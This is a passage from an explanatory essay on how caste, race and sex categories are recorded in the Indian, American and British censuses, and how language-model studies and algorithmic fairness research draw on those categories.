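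That advantage matters little if the office can't interpret the answers. When one person gives a surname, another a clan and a third an occupation, someone has to decide which caste each of them meant, and those decisions work like edit rules.

Language models might help with this work. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026) describes a program that uses pretrained models to match messy entries to a standard list. On job titles that enumerators wrote down in the 1940 United States census, the program's first choice was the correct code about 54% of the time. Dasanaike did not test it on caste names, which could be easier or harder to match.

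The count has begun, and enumerators were due to visit Ladakh and other snow-bound areas in September 2026. According to a later report by Ranjan, also titled *Census 2027* (2026), the door-to-door count in most of the country starts on 25 January 2027. It begins earlier in Uttar Pradesh, Goa, Uttarakhand and Punjab, which have upcoming elections, and people there could start filling in their own forms in November. National caste figures will therefore not be available for some time, and the models in the studies below learned about caste without them.

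### Guessing a category from a name

Many Indian surnames are clues to caste. Gaurav Sood and Suriyan Laohaprapanon used the 2011 survey's records of about 140 million people to build a software package, outkast. A user enters a surname and, optionally, a state and year of birth. The package returns the shares of people with that surname whom the survey recorded as Scheduled Caste, Scheduled Tribe and "other".

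outkast is in effect a lookup table, so it can make only the distinctions in its data. Its "other" category combines OBC and General, and even the most distinctive Brahmin surname comes back as "other".

Language models' training data includes information about names from many other sources, so the models can try to classify people into all four reservation categories. Dasanaike gave several models a person's name and district and told them to return only GEN, OBC, SC or ST. The names from Bihar came from land records that state the owner's jati, which someone must have converted into a reservation category. The names from Rajasthan belonged to elected village heads, whose category is on record.

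In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) first ran these tests on 300 names from each state, with 75 in each category, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table gives the later results, as the percentage of names in each recorded category that a model classified correctly.

| Model and state | SC | ST | OBC | General | Overall |
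|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, Rajasthan | 56.0 | 66.7 | 61.3 | 46.7 | 57.7 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, Bihar | 93.3 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 72.0 | 75.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4, Rajasthan | 33.3 | 77.3 | 24.0 | 21.3 | 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4, Bihar | 72.0 | 85.3 | 60.0 | 38.7 | 64.0 |
| GLM-5-Turbo, Rajasthan | 2.7 | 50.7 | 18.7 | 86.7 | 39.7 |
| GLM-5-Turbo, Bihar | 56.0 | 50.7 | 45.3 | 82.7 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus, Rajasthan | 5.3 | 97.3 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 27.3 |
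| Qwen3.5-Plus, Bihar | 49.3 | 97.3 | 22.7 | 37.3 | 51.7 |

A high score in one category can be misleading. Qwen3.5-Plus correctly classified 97% of the Scheduled Tribe members in Rajasthan but misclassified nearly everyone else there, so it probably answered "ST" for almost every name. A model's score for one category in one state is also uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, and several of Gemini's scores changed by 8 or 9 points between the January and October versions of the work. Gemini's overall scores in the two states differ by nearly 18 points, which is too much for sampling error to explain.

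Gemini correctly classified 93% of Scheduled Caste members in Bihar. Dasanaike's explanation is that names there often include a caste surname. Paswan, Chamar and Dusadh, for instance, are well-known Scheduled Caste surnames. Names in Rajasthan have fewer consistent markers of caste.

This explanation is plausible, but the two samples differ in other ways besides state. One consists of landowners and the other of elected politicians, and the correct answers come from different kinds of record. A fairer comparison would use the same kind of record in both states.

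The list of allowed answers also limits what the test can measure. In the American part of the study, where models guessed voters' race, Dasanaike counted answers outside the list as wrong, and he presumably did the same in the Indian part. A model that answered "Paswan" instead of "SC" would then get no credit, even though its answer was more specific.

In the American test, when Dasanaike cut the prompt down to a name and a location, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused to answer or gave an answer not on the list for 1,842 of 2,000 voters. Its accuracy fell from 75% to 7%, although what it had learned about names had not changed.

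Gemini did far better with members of India's parliament. Some seats are open only to Scheduled Caste (SC) or Scheduled Tribe (ST) candidates, and Gemini correctly classified 99.2% of the 131 members elected to these seats in 2024 as SC or ST. This task is easier, since answering "SC" every time would be right for about 64% of them.

Gemini may also have recognised the politicians. Dasanaike raises this concern about American officials, whose race often appears online. It applies at least as strongly to Indian members of parliament, because official lists mark their constituencies "SC" or "ST". The land records of ordinary owners in Bihar are better evidence that a model can infer a category from a name.

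Models can also work with finer categories when a researcher supplies them. Nepal's census lists castes and ethnic groups by name, and Dasanaike asked models to sort Nepali voters into those groups. Gemini's estimates of the largest groups' population shares were off by 1.3 percentage points on average. It estimated the Kami, a Dalit caste, at 6.2% of the population, compared with 4.8% in the census. Errors about individuals can cancel out in the totals, but this result suggests that the model gave four broad answers in the Indian test because of the prompt, not because it knew no finer categories.

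### Caste in stories and stereotypes

Seth and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states, and let it choose the characters' castes. Half of the prompts asked it to mention the main characters' caste where relevant. The researchers then looked up each caste on the central and state governments' lists and coded it as General, OBC, SC or ST. For example, they coded a story about Dhobis in Uttar Pradesh as SC.

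With the plainest prompt, General castes appeared far more often than they would in proportion to their share of the population. In stories about births, the excess ranged from 34 percentage points in Odisha to 54 in Uttar Pradesh. In stories about deaths, it ranged from 23 points in Tamil Nadu to 57 in Uttar Pradesh.

The researchers also showed GPT-4 its earlier stories and asked for "another" or "a different" one. This sometimes overcorrected. When they asked for "another" birth story, General castes became too rare in Rajasthan and Odisha but remained too common in Tamil Nadu and Uttar Pradesh.

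The population shares used in these comparisons are not fully reliable. Seth and colleagues attribute them to the 2011 Census, which asked only about SC and ST status and so could not have supplied the OBC and General shares. They also give the combined national share of SC, ST and OBC as 64% in one place, but their separate figures elsewhere add up to 69%. A five-point error would matter for the small differences, but it could not account for an excess of 54 points.

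Seth and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 exaggerates the dominance of groups that are already common in its training data. This could be true, but they had no access to that data and could not compare it with GPT-4's stories.

GPT-4 wrote about particular castes, which differed by state: Rajputs in Rajasthan, Khandayats in Odisha, Chettiars and Vellalars in Tamil Nadu. The researchers later recoded these castes as "General", so the totals show less about the model's own categories than the specific caste names do.

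GPT-4's coverage of non-dominant groups was patchier. In its stories about deaths in Odisha, it often described people from these groups simply as "tribal", without naming a tribe. The researchers could not find 18.2% of the caste names in stories set in Odisha on any official list or on the web, compared with 2.4% in stories set in Uttar Pradesh.

The wedding stories show how much the coding affects the result. In everyday Indian usage, a marriage between two different General castes is an inter-caste marriage, and GPT-4 appeared to use the term this way. Seth and colleagues followed official-style statistics, which count a marriage as inter-caste only if the spouses belong to different categories (General, OBC or SC).

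Even by this narrower definition, a far larger share of marriages were inter-caste in GPT-4's stories than in reality. The rates were close to those expected if the bride's and groom's groups were chosen independently. For example, if 20% of people were General, 50% OBC and 30% SC, independent choice would make 62% of weddings inter-caste. GPT-4 may have learned the everyday meaning of the term but not how strongly caste affects whom people marry. It may also have favoured stories about couples who overcome prejudice, which were common in its output.

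Researchers who test models for stereotypes often use other categories. *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) describes pairs of people through cues, such as wearing the sacred thread associated with Brahmins, without naming their groups. It then asks questions the text does not answer, such as which of the two is a criminal, so the correct response is "unknown".

The bias score is 0 if a model always answers "unknown" or favors neither person overall, and 1 if it always picks the stereotypical person. A model that picks someone in 80% of cases, and picks the stereotypical person in 90% of those, scores 0.64.

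Across eight models with publicly available weights, caste had the highest average score of the six characteristics tested, at 0.60. Its scores ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.71 for Llama-3.3-70B. Adding instructions to be fair and five worked examples lowered the average for caste to 0.23 and the average for age, the next highest, to about 0.09. Two commercial models started with lower caste scores, 0.23 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 0.15 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and both fell to 0.01 with the examples.

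The caste groups in this test are Brahmin, Kshatriya, Vaishya and Dalit. None of them is a reservation category, and the first three are varnas that each cover many castes. Ten annotators in India checked 16 possible cues, and the researchers kept the six that the annotators largely agreed on. Only one of the six, the phrase "is outcast", is for Dalits.

This wording may have raised the caste score, because "outcast" by itself suggests someone whom others reject. It can't be the whole explanation, since some models, such as Llama-3.1-8B (0.48), also scored high when the text named the castes directly.

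### Official groupings or caste as people live it

A model that had learned mainly the state's groupings would treat different castes in one category alike. It would also treat the same caste differently in states where the caste's official status differs, even in matters unrelated to quotas. If the model had instead learned caste as people live it, its answers would distinguish between castes within a category and reflect how each caste's standing varies from place to place.

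The studies give some evidence of the second kind of knowledge. GPT-4 named castes that suited each state and appeared to use "inter-caste" in its everyday sense, and Gemini handled Nepal's named castes. Models have also learned something about the official lists, because linking the surname Paswan to "SC" requires learning which names go with which category. The studies don't establish which kind of knowledge models rely on when they predict other things about a person. The four-way results come from categories that Dasanaike put in the prompt or that Seth and colleagues applied to finished stories, so they can't show that a model divides people into those four groups internally.

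Official and lived caste also overlap. People apply for OBC certificates, compete for reserved places and vote with their category in mind, so an official grouping can become part of how they see themselves.

Some test data mix the two kinds of category. Santhosh, Akshay Govind and colleagues (2025), in *IndiCASA*, used language models to draft sentences about stereotypes, which experts then reviewed. The sentences include a "Nai family" of barbers, an "OBC family" in a bungalow and a "scheduled Tribe family" in a farmhouse. A Nai family belongs to a particular caste, while an "OBC family" could belong to any of hundreds. An average score over such sentences can't show which kind of category a model has learned.

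Dhobis could help researchers test whether a caste's official status affects what models predict about its members, because they are a Scheduled Caste in Uttar Pradesh but not in Maharashtra. Researchers could give a model the same description of a Dhobi family, changing only the state, and ask it to predict whom the children will marry, what work they will do and how the neighbours will treat them. Since customs also differ between the states, they would need to compare the answers with those for Chamars, who are a Scheduled Caste in both. If the predictions changed much more for Dhobis than for Chamars, official status would be a likely reason, though local differences specific to Dhobis could also contribute.

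The land records from Bihar link each name to a jati as well as a reservation category, so researchers could run another test by asking a model for both. If the model often got the category right but the jati wrong, it would probably have learned to connect names directly with categories. If its mistakes about categories mostly followed from mistakes about jatis, it would more likely be identifying the jati first and then recalling which category it belongs to. Dasanaike asked only for the category, so the published results don't show which of these happens.

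## Race categories in the United States census and in fairness research

While India is reviving its full caste count, the United States government has proposed to stop asking about race in its census. Much of the research on whether AI systems treat groups fairly is American and compares people by race, and there is mixed evidence that the racial categories it uses come from the census. A common method of guessing people's race requires census tables, but a review of 60 fairness papers found none that used the census's list of races.

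### From "Mexican" in 1930 to the standard of 1977

The first census, in 1790, sorted people into "free white males", "free white females", "all other free persons" and "slaves", according to *Counting Race* (Mandapat and colleagues, 2025). Every census since has recorded race in some form, though the list of answers has changed.

The census listed "Mexican" as a race only in 1930. Enumerators had counted most Mexican Americans as white in 1920 and did so again in 1940, so a family's recorded race could change twice in 20 years. In the 1960s, Hispanic activists asked for a count of Hispanics as a minority, which would help them use the Voting Rights Act. Ventura and Flores explain in *The "Rise" of Multiracials?* (2025) that government officials and some other activists did not want a Hispanic race, and insisted that Mexicans and Puerto Ricans were white Americans who would assimilate. The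 compromise was a separate question about Hispanic origin, which went to some households in 1970. One answer was "Central or South American", and some people in the central and southern United States probably ticked it by mistake.

Census enumerators originally decided which race to write down. Some households began filling in their own forms in 1960, and *The Multiracial Complication* (Starr and Pao, 2024) dates self-identification to 1970, when the Census Bureau fully adopted a census by post. This changed what the categories meant without changing their names. "White" in 1950 usually meant that an enumerator saw someone as white, and in 1970 it meant that somebody in the household had ticked the box.

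In 1977 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for federal statistics, issued a standard for how all federal agencies classify race and ethnicity. It listed four races (American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, black, and white) and treated Hispanic origin as an ethnicity, which a person of any race could have. OMB said that these categories were not "scientific or anthropological in nature".

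### More than one race, and one question instead of two

The 1977 standard allowed each person only one race. In the 1990s a movement of a few thousand people, led mostly by white women with black husbands, campaigned for a multiracial category so that their children would not have to choose. Civil rights groups feared that this would reduce the official number of black Americans. OMB revised the standard in 1997, and since the 2000 census people have been able to tick more than one race. For civil rights purposes, the government counts someone who ticks white and one minority race as a member of that minority, so a person who is multiracial in the published totals can be counted as black in a voting rights case.

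OMB revised the standard again in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026). The new version uses a single question, "What is your race and/or ethnicity?", and lists "Hispanic or Latino" alongside the races. It also adds a category for people with Middle Eastern or North African origins, whom the government had automatically classified as white.

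The Census Bureau compared separate and combined questions in a 2015 test. The table gives the percentage of people who chose each group, alone or with other groups, as reported by Starr and Pao.

| Group | Separate questions | Combined question |
|---|---|---|
| White | 78.6 | 75.2 |
| Black | 8.3 | 8.1 |
| Hispanic | 11.3 | 12.5 |
| Some other race | 10.2 | 1.5 |

The combined question on race and Hispanic origin nearly emptied the category "some other race", which many Hispanics had used because none of the listed races suited them. Some researchers worry that it also hides Afro-Latinos. Someone who would have answered "Hispanic" to one question and "black" to the other may tick only "Hispanic" when there is one question. In the test, about 70% of Hispanics ticked only "Hispanic". A model trained on those answers could distinguish the black and white people in that group only through other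 fields.

The 2024 standard is reaching federal surveys slowly. OMB has given agencies until September 2029 to adopt it. In May 2026 the Census Bureau dropped a plan to use it in the 2027 American Community Survey, a large annual household survey, and will keep using the 1997 standard there. Some conservatives oppose the new categories. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026) quotes the Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by OMB's current director, which argues that finer racial categories generate more grievances and more policies based on race.

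### How new coding rules produced a multiracial boom

The census counted 9 million multiracial Americans in 2010 (2.9% of the population) and 33.8 million in 2020 (10.2%). Newspapers reported this 276% increase in the count as a "multiracial boom", but the American Community Survey had estimated the share at only 3.4% in 2019.

Starr and Pao trace much of the difference to two changes in the 2020 census. For the first time, the form asked people who ticked white or black to write in their "origins". An algorithm then compared up to six origins with the ticked race and added another race if any origin did not fit.

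| Race the person ticked | Origin the person wrote | Race the Bureau recorded |
|---|---|---|
| White | Argentina | White and some other race |
| Black | Dominican Republic | Black and some other race |
| White | South African | White and black |
| White | English, German and Cherokee | White and American Indian |

This edit rule treated "white" and "South African" as inconsistent answers, although most South Africans in the United States are white. The rule for civil rights data then changes their race a second time, because it counts anyone who is white and black as black. An immigrant who ticked only "white" could therefore be counted as black in a redistricting case.

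The multiracial count rose by almost 700% among people aged 65 or over, and by less in younger groups. This is good evidence that the increase was not mainly social, because mixed marriages or new attitudes should have raised the count most among the young.

Ventura and Flores tested the explanation with the Current Population Survey, a government survey that kept its race questions and nearly all of its processing the same between 2010 and 2020. In the American Community Survey, which adopted the new coding in 2020, the multiracial share of Hispanics rose from about 4.5% in 2010 to 40% in 2020, but the Current Population Survey showed no such jump. After adjusting for age, income, education and similar factors, the odds that a Hispanic person was multiracial were 15.7 times as high in the 2021 American Community Survey as in the 2010 one. When Ventura and Flores undid the new coding as well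 as they could, the ratio fell to 0.8. In the Current Population Survey, it was 1.0.

Researchers conclude that changes in how the census coded answers about race doubled the multiracial count in the whole population and increased it sevenfold among Hispanics. Some of the growth was real, because each generation includes more multiracial people than the one before. *New York City's Burgeoning Multiracial Population* (2023), by the city's own analysts, similarly attributes the doubling of the city's multiracial count partly to the new questionnaire and partly to real change, and notes that the rise affected the counts of other groups. The city's recorded black population fell by 84,400 between 2010 and 2020.

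The national estimates are indirect because the Bureau has not published totals under the old rules or released the original answers. The Bureau considers the new methods an improvement because they reflect more fully how people identify. Some people who ticked "white" and wrote "Cherokee" would surely agree that they are both, and neither study can show how many would object. Starr and Pao argue that the Bureau should leave such answers unchanged, since an ancestor's origin may not be part of a person's identity.

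A model trained on the 2010 and 2020 records, without notes on the coding, would learn that older Americans had rapidly become multiracial. Language models may have learned the same mistake from the news. As late as August 2024, the *New York Times* reported multiracial counts from 2000 to 2023 as if the Bureau had measured them the same way throughout. The training text of newer models probably includes the corrections too. Researchers could ask a model why the count rose to see which explanation it gives.

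### The proposal to end the race question

The Census Bureau's proposed rule *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans*, published on 10 September 2026, would remove race and ethnicity from the 2030 census form. The other half of the rule would change which residents the census counts and where it counts them.

The Bureau's main reason is constitutional. It argues that the census exists to divide seats in the House of Representatives among the states, and that the count should be "colorblind" and free of questions about "immaterial personal characteristics". *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* (Contreras, 2026) also reports two practical reasons. The Bureau expects that more people would answer a shorter form, and that it could get some of the information from existing government records.

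The Census Bureau's latest field test ended in August 2026 in Huntsville, Alabama, and Spartanburg, South Carolina. Its form still asked about race and ethnicity, using the 2020 wording, so the test can't show whether a form that left out race and ethnicity would get more responses.

Opponents of removing the census questions on race argue that the country would lose data it needs to draw voting districts and enforce laws against discrimination. MALDEF (2026), a Latino civil rights organisation that brings voting rights cases, told the Census Bureau that it relies on census data to investigate complaints and win in court. Brookings' *The Trump administration wants to eliminate census questions on race* (2026) warns of harm to Native American rights and funding. In *Proposal to End Race and Ethnicity Data in 2030 Census* (2026), the Insights Association, a trade body for market researchers,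 predicts "significant costs and huge risk" for the many industries that use its members' work.

Another objection is that officials would decide people's race for them. The Bureau already combines records from several sources to assign race when it works with administrative data. Contreras points out that the proposal does not specify whether this system would replace people's own answers in 2030. If it did, the United States would partly return to its practice before 1970, with a database assigning race instead of an enumerator.

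The rule is still a proposal. The comment period closed on 2 November with 149,928 comments, according to the campaign site Hands Off Our Census (2026). The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026) reports that most of them opposed the rule, although 45 House Republicans wrote in support. An outside analysis of the first 52,424 published comments found that 86% opposed it. People who feel strongly are the most likely to comment, so these figures are a poor measure of public opinion. The Bureau must send Congress the census topics by 1 April 2027 and the exact questions by 1 April 2028. Lawsuits are likely, and a new administration could reverse the plan in 2029.

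The American Community Survey, the Current Population Survey and other federal surveys could still ask about race. But they reach only a sample of households, which matters most for small groups and small areas.

### Guessing race from a surname and an address

American law generally forbids lenders to ask applicants their race, except for mortgages. Analysts who have to guess it often use a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines two clues:

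P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

The first term on the right is the share of people with a given surname who belong to each race. The second is the share of each race's national population that lives in a given place. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the analyst multiplies the two terms for each race and scales the results so they add up to 100%.

Suppose a country has only white and black residents, and an applicant called Carter lives in a neighbourhood of 4,400 people. All the figures are invented.

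| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people called Carter | 60% | 40% |
| Residents of the neighbourhood | 2,000 | 2,400 |
| Residents of the country | 200 million | 40 million |
| Share of the group living in the neighbourhood | 0.001% | 0.006% |
| Product, in units of 0.001% | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 |
| Estimated probability | 20% | 80% |

The result is higher than both the share of Carters who are black (40%) and the share of the neighbourhood's residents who are black (55%) because black people are only a sixth of the country's population. The surname and the neighbourhood each raise the probability well above that starting point, and together they raise it further than either does alone.

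The method assumes that surname and place are independent within each race. Bayes' theorem uses P(place | race, surname), the share of people with that race and surname who live in the place. Analysts rarely have these figures, so they use P(place | race), without the surname.

The assumption can fail when a category is broad. Lee is a common surname among white, black and Asian Americans, and the Asian Lees are mostly of Chinese or Korean descent. In a neighbourhood whose Asian residents are nearly all Indian, a person called Lee is less likely to be Asian than the method estimates, because it assumes the Asian residents have the same mix of surnames as Asians nationally. The census form has separate boxes for Indian, Chinese and Korean, but the surname table merges them into one group. Some of the error therefore comes from the table's categories, and finer ones would reduce it.

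Analysts need two sets of census tables. One gives the racial make-up of each surname held by at least 100 people, which the Bureau has compiled from the full census. The other gives the number of people of each race in small areas and nationally. The surname table puts all Hispanics in one group whatever their race, so most of the 2020 recoding would not change it. It would change where the Bureau recoded non-Hispanic people, for example from "white" to "white and American Indian".

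If the 2030 census does not ask about race, these tables will become outdated. Surnames should change fairly slowly, through migration and marriage, but a neighbourhood can change a lot in ten years. Suppose Carter's neighbourhood now has 3,400 white and 1,000 black residents, and the national totals haven't changed. The probability that Carter is black would be about 50%, but an analyst using the old table would still put it at 80%.

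An error like this could hide discrimination. If the new white residents are richer than their neighbours, a bank will approve more of their loans. An audit that uses the old table would count many of those approvals as loans to black applicants and make the bank look fairer than it is.

The American Community Survey could supply newer figures for neighbourhoods, though with wider margins of error. It would be a poor source for rare surnames, since a sample might include only one or two people with each name. The Bureau could also build tables from the races it assigns using government records, but an auditor's guesses about people's race would then depend on the government's guesses.

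Even with good tables, people disagree about whether companies should infer race at all. *Imperfect Inferences*, by Rieke, Hsu and colleagues, describes two sides. One wants companies to infer race so that they can find and address discrimination. The other considers the guesses too inaccurate and the categories themselves doubtful, and fears that companies would adjust their algorithms when more radical change is needed.

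Language models can make similar guesses without being given the tables, as GPT-4o did for American voters in Dasanaike's study. Researchers would still need people's own answers to find out how often such a model is wrong, and for which groups.

### Arguments about race as a fixed attribute

The surname method gives each person a set of probabilities, but it still assumes that each person has one correct race. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2019) objects to this assumption in fairness research generally. It argues that researchers treat race as a single variable with a few values and leave out the social, economic and political history that produced those values. Many of the resulting methods also treat groups as interchangeable. A formula that compares group 0 with group 1 works the same way whether group 1 is black, Native American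 or left-handed, although these groups have been treated very differently.

The census disputes show why a single race variable may not be enough. A woman might tick "white", have a Cherokee great-grandmother, and look Hispanic to a stranger. Her entry in a race field would then depend on whether the field recorded identity, ancestry or appearance. If a landlord turned her away because of her looks, only the entry based on appearance would reveal the discrimination.

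Benthall and Haynes argue that race is a ranking more than a personal trait. In their account, American institutions created "black" and "white" as unequal positions, and the categories still carry that inequality. Designers therefore face a dilemma, because a system that ignores race will reproduce inequalities already in its data, but one that uses racial categories helps preserve the ranking. Benthall and Haynes propose first using an algorithm to find patterns of segregation in the data, such as in where people live, and then using those patterns instead of the official categories.

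Lawyers who bring discrimination cases reply that they need groups a court recognises. MALDEF could hardly win a voting rights case on behalf of a cluster found by an algorithm, even if the people in it had plainly been excluded. The clusters might also change whenever someone reran the algorithm on new data. A fall in the error gap between two groups from 12 points to 8 is an improvement only if the groups are the same in both years.

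That is a strong argument for stable categories, but official ones are not always stable. The 2020 recoding moved millions of people between groups without changing the groups' names, so an analyst who compared white Americans in 2010 and 2020 would have been comparing groups selected in different ways. Legal categories can also be too broad to show who is being harmed, as when people from the Middle East count as white.

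The two sides are closer than they sound, because researchers can keep a fixed list of categories and still do what Hanna and colleagues ask, which is to explain how they measured race and why they chose those categories. A good audit could use the legal categories for comparisons over time and add another measure suited to the harm being studied. If a lender sees only names and addresses, the race they suggest may matter more than the race the applicant would report. For a face recognition system, skin tone may be more useful than either inferred or self-reported race.

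*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, argues that people who build algorithms now make decisions that once belonged to judges, because they choose which variables to treat as stand-ins for race. The article says this choice is political and that statistics alone can't settle it. For instance, showing that a postcode predicts race doesn't settle whether a lender should be allowed to use it.

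### What 60 fairness papers used

If fairness researchers simply inherited the state's categories, their papers should use the census list or something close to it. In *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023) examined 60 fairness papers that mentioned race, all published between 2018 and 2020 at FAccT, a leading conference on fairness in computing.

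Of the 60 papers, 24 used specific racial categories, 12 defined race in the abstract without specifying groups, and 24 discussed race without formal categories. The papers with specific categories used 14 different schemas. The table shows how many papers used each type, and some used more than one.

| Type of schema | Papers |
|---|---|
| Black and white | 11 |
| More than two races | 8 |
| White and non-white | 3 |
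| Black and non-black | 2 |
| Skin tone | 2 |

None of the 60 papers used the exact census schema, and Abdu and colleagues found no sign that researchers followed any common standard. Nearly half of the papers described race in terms of legal protection, but those papers still used different groups.

Technical constraints also shaped the categories researchers used. Some fairness algorithms accept only two groups, so researchers reduced race to "white" and "not white". Others merged small groups to get more stable statistics or to save computing time. In one paper, the data had no sensitive attribute, so the researchers used the first yes-or-no variable in the file instead.

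These results are evidence against the idea that fairness research takes its race categories directly from the census form. They are weaker evidence against indirect influence, because a schema could draw on the census without matching it exactly. The 2010 census had 15 boxes for race and a separate question on Hispanic origin, and few researchers would have had data in that form. All the schemas with more than two races included black and white, and most included Hispanic and Asian. All four are also groups in the federal standard.

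Some categories came from government offices other than the Census Bureau. Four papers justified their choice of categories by what the data contained. One, an audit, combined race and ethnicity in a single field because the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office had recorded them that way. Abdu and colleagues conclude that people who collect data influence fairness research by ruling out some analyses and by supplying default categories.

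The papers were least clear about multiracial people. Only three of the 24 explained how they had classified them. One had a "mixed" group, another put them under "other", and the third left them out. Suppose a system wrongly rejects 10% of white applicants, 20% of the 900 who ticked only "black", and 12% of the 300 who ticked both "black" and "white". If the auditor leaves out those 300 people, the gap between black and white applicants is 10 percentage points. If the auditor counts them as black, as the civil rights rule does, the gap is 8 points. This choice matters more now that the multiracial share is 10.2%, up from 2.9%, and much of that increase came from the Bureau's coding.

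Fifteen of the 24 papers that Abdu and colleagues reviewed gave no reason for their categories. Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, criticizes later work for the same omission, so the practice seems to have continued after the period they covered. Their sample comes from one conference and excludes audits by companies or governments, which may follow official categories more closely because of legal duties. They also coded what the papers said about race but did not trace each dataset back to the form that first recorded people's race. Doing so would show how many of the 14 schemas began as official lists and were later shortened.

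## The sex and gender field

Official forms have changed their lists of races many times, but the field for sex has usually had the same two answers, male and female. It is hard to know which fact about a person these answers record. Sex recorded at birth is what a doctor or midwife entered, usually after looking at the baby's genitals. Legal sex is what the state recognises now and prints on identity documents, and some countries let people change it. Gender identity is a person's own sense of being a woman, a man, both or neither. *Sex and gender classification in clinical decision-support tools* also lists biological traits such as chromosomes, hormones and reproductive organs, which the entry made at birth does not fully describe.

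For most people these facts agree. Vera and Tom, two invented patients, are exceptions.

| | Ines | Vera | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex recorded at birth | female | male | female |
| Legal sex now | female | female | female |
| Gender identity | woman | woman | man |

Suppose one hospital copies its "sex" field from the birth register, a second copies it from identity cards, and a third asks the patient. Vera is "M" at the first hospital and "F" at the other two. Tom is "F" at the first two and "M" at the third. If a developer merges the three files, the column's meaning varies from row to row. The training data for a model that predicts prostate cancer will then include a few cases among people marked "F", and the column does not show whether they are people like Vera or typing errors.

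The rest of the data would not show which fact the field recorded. In Britain about one adult in 200 is trans, meaning that their gender identity differs from their sex registered at birth, so the field would have the same value for roughly 995 people in 1,000 whichever fact it recorded. Models trained on different versions of the field would have almost the same overall accuracy and would differ mainly in how they treated people like Vera and Tom.

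Researchers can sometimes work out what a field means from information outside the data. *Sex, gender, and sociodemographic factors associated with repeated prescription refills*, a study of people with chronic pain in Quebec, treats the sex field in the province's health records as sex at birth because its data end in 2020 and residents could not request a change to their birth certificates until 2022. The date of that legal change does not appear in the records. Other fields have no clear meaning. The US register of healthcare providers has a "gender" field with the answers male, female, X and U, which, according to *Beyond the Binary*, match neither sex nor gender identity.

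life2vec's developers removed everyone whose registered sex had changed. This would exclude Vera but not Tom, whose entry has always been "female".

### A misread question in England and Wales

Few countries had asked their whole population about gender identity before England and Wales did so in the 2021 census. The form included a voluntary question for people aged 16 or over: "Is the gender you identify with the same as your sex registered at birth?" Respondents could tick "Yes", or tick "No" and write in their identity. In the published results, 262,112 people (0.54%) answered "No" and 6% skipped the question.

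The sociologist Michael Biggs thought these results implausible as soon as they appeared. They showed more trans people in Newham, a London borough where many people speak English as a second language, than in Brighton, which is known for its large gay and trans community. In *Counting transgender people in Britain*, Biggs traces the wording to a transgender campaigning organisation in 2007 and argues that it confused a substantial number of people.

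The best evidence for this comes from a comparison with Scotland, where the 2022 census form included the question "Do you consider yourself to be trans, or have a trans history?" The form also defined "trans" and gave examples. The table shows the share of people counted as trans in each census, calculated from figures in the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of statistics on gender identity* (2024).

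| Main language | England and Wales | Scotland |
|---|---|---|
| English (or Welsh in Wales) | 0.42% | 0.43% |
| Another, speaks English well or very well | 1.48% | 0.65% |
| Another, speaks English badly or not at all | 2.24% | 0.47% |

The two censuses found almost the same rate among people whose main language is English. Among people with little or no English, the rate in England and Wales was nearly five times the rate in Scotland. If the true rate for this group were 0.47%, about four in five of its "No" answers would have been mistakes. Because correct "No" answers would be so rare, fewer than 2% of the group would have had to misread the question for mistakes to outnumber them this much.

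The true rate may be somewhat higher than Scotland's. A confused person who ticked "No" was counted as trans in England and Wales but as not trans in Scotland, so confusion could have raised the English and Welsh figure and lowered the Scottish one.

Other details suggest that some people misread the question. In England and Wales, 45% of the people counted as trans gave no specific identity that the census could code, compared with 16% in Scotland. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which ran the census, suggested that some might not have known how to describe their identity in English or might have wanted to write as little as possible. That could explain the missing answers, but not why more people with poor English ticked "No". Biggs adds that most of the people the ONS classed as trans were heterosexual, whereas the great majority of trans people in Scotland were not.

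The Office for Statistics Regulation concluded in September 2024 that the question "did not work as intended". It still considered the national estimate of about one in 200 unlikely to be materially misleading, because the estimate was close to Scotland's 0.44% and to figures from Canada and the United States. It could not give the same assurance about some detailed breakdowns, including those for local areas with many people who might have misunderstood the question.

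The Office for National Statistics (ONS) asked for a lower status for its gender identity figures, which are now "official statistics in development" instead of accredited ones. In *Better understanding the strengths and limitations of gender identity statistics* (2024), the ONS's deputy head, Emma Rourke, maintained that the national figures were broadly consistent with other sources but accepted that they could be biased among people who did not speak English well.

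If a developer trained a classifier on these census records to predict who is trans, poor English would be one of its most useful clues, because people who spoke little or no English were five times as likely to be counted as trans as people whose main language was English. The classifier would partly be detecting who had misread the form. Testing it on Scottish records would probably expose the error, but testing it on other records from the same census would not, because they contain the same mistakes. Training it on more of those records would only make its predictions more confident. This is a prediction from the published tables, and researchers with access to both censuses could check it.

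Something similar may already have happened in medical research. England's GP Patient Survey uses the same question as the census, and Biggs reports that an article in *BMJ Open* used the survey's answers to claim that trans people have three times the average risk of dementia. People with dementia may be more likely than others to misread the question, which could produce such a link even if being trans had no effect on the risk. The survey is also a poor check on the census, because the same wording could cause the same mistakes in both.

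### "Gender" renamed "sex" in American health data

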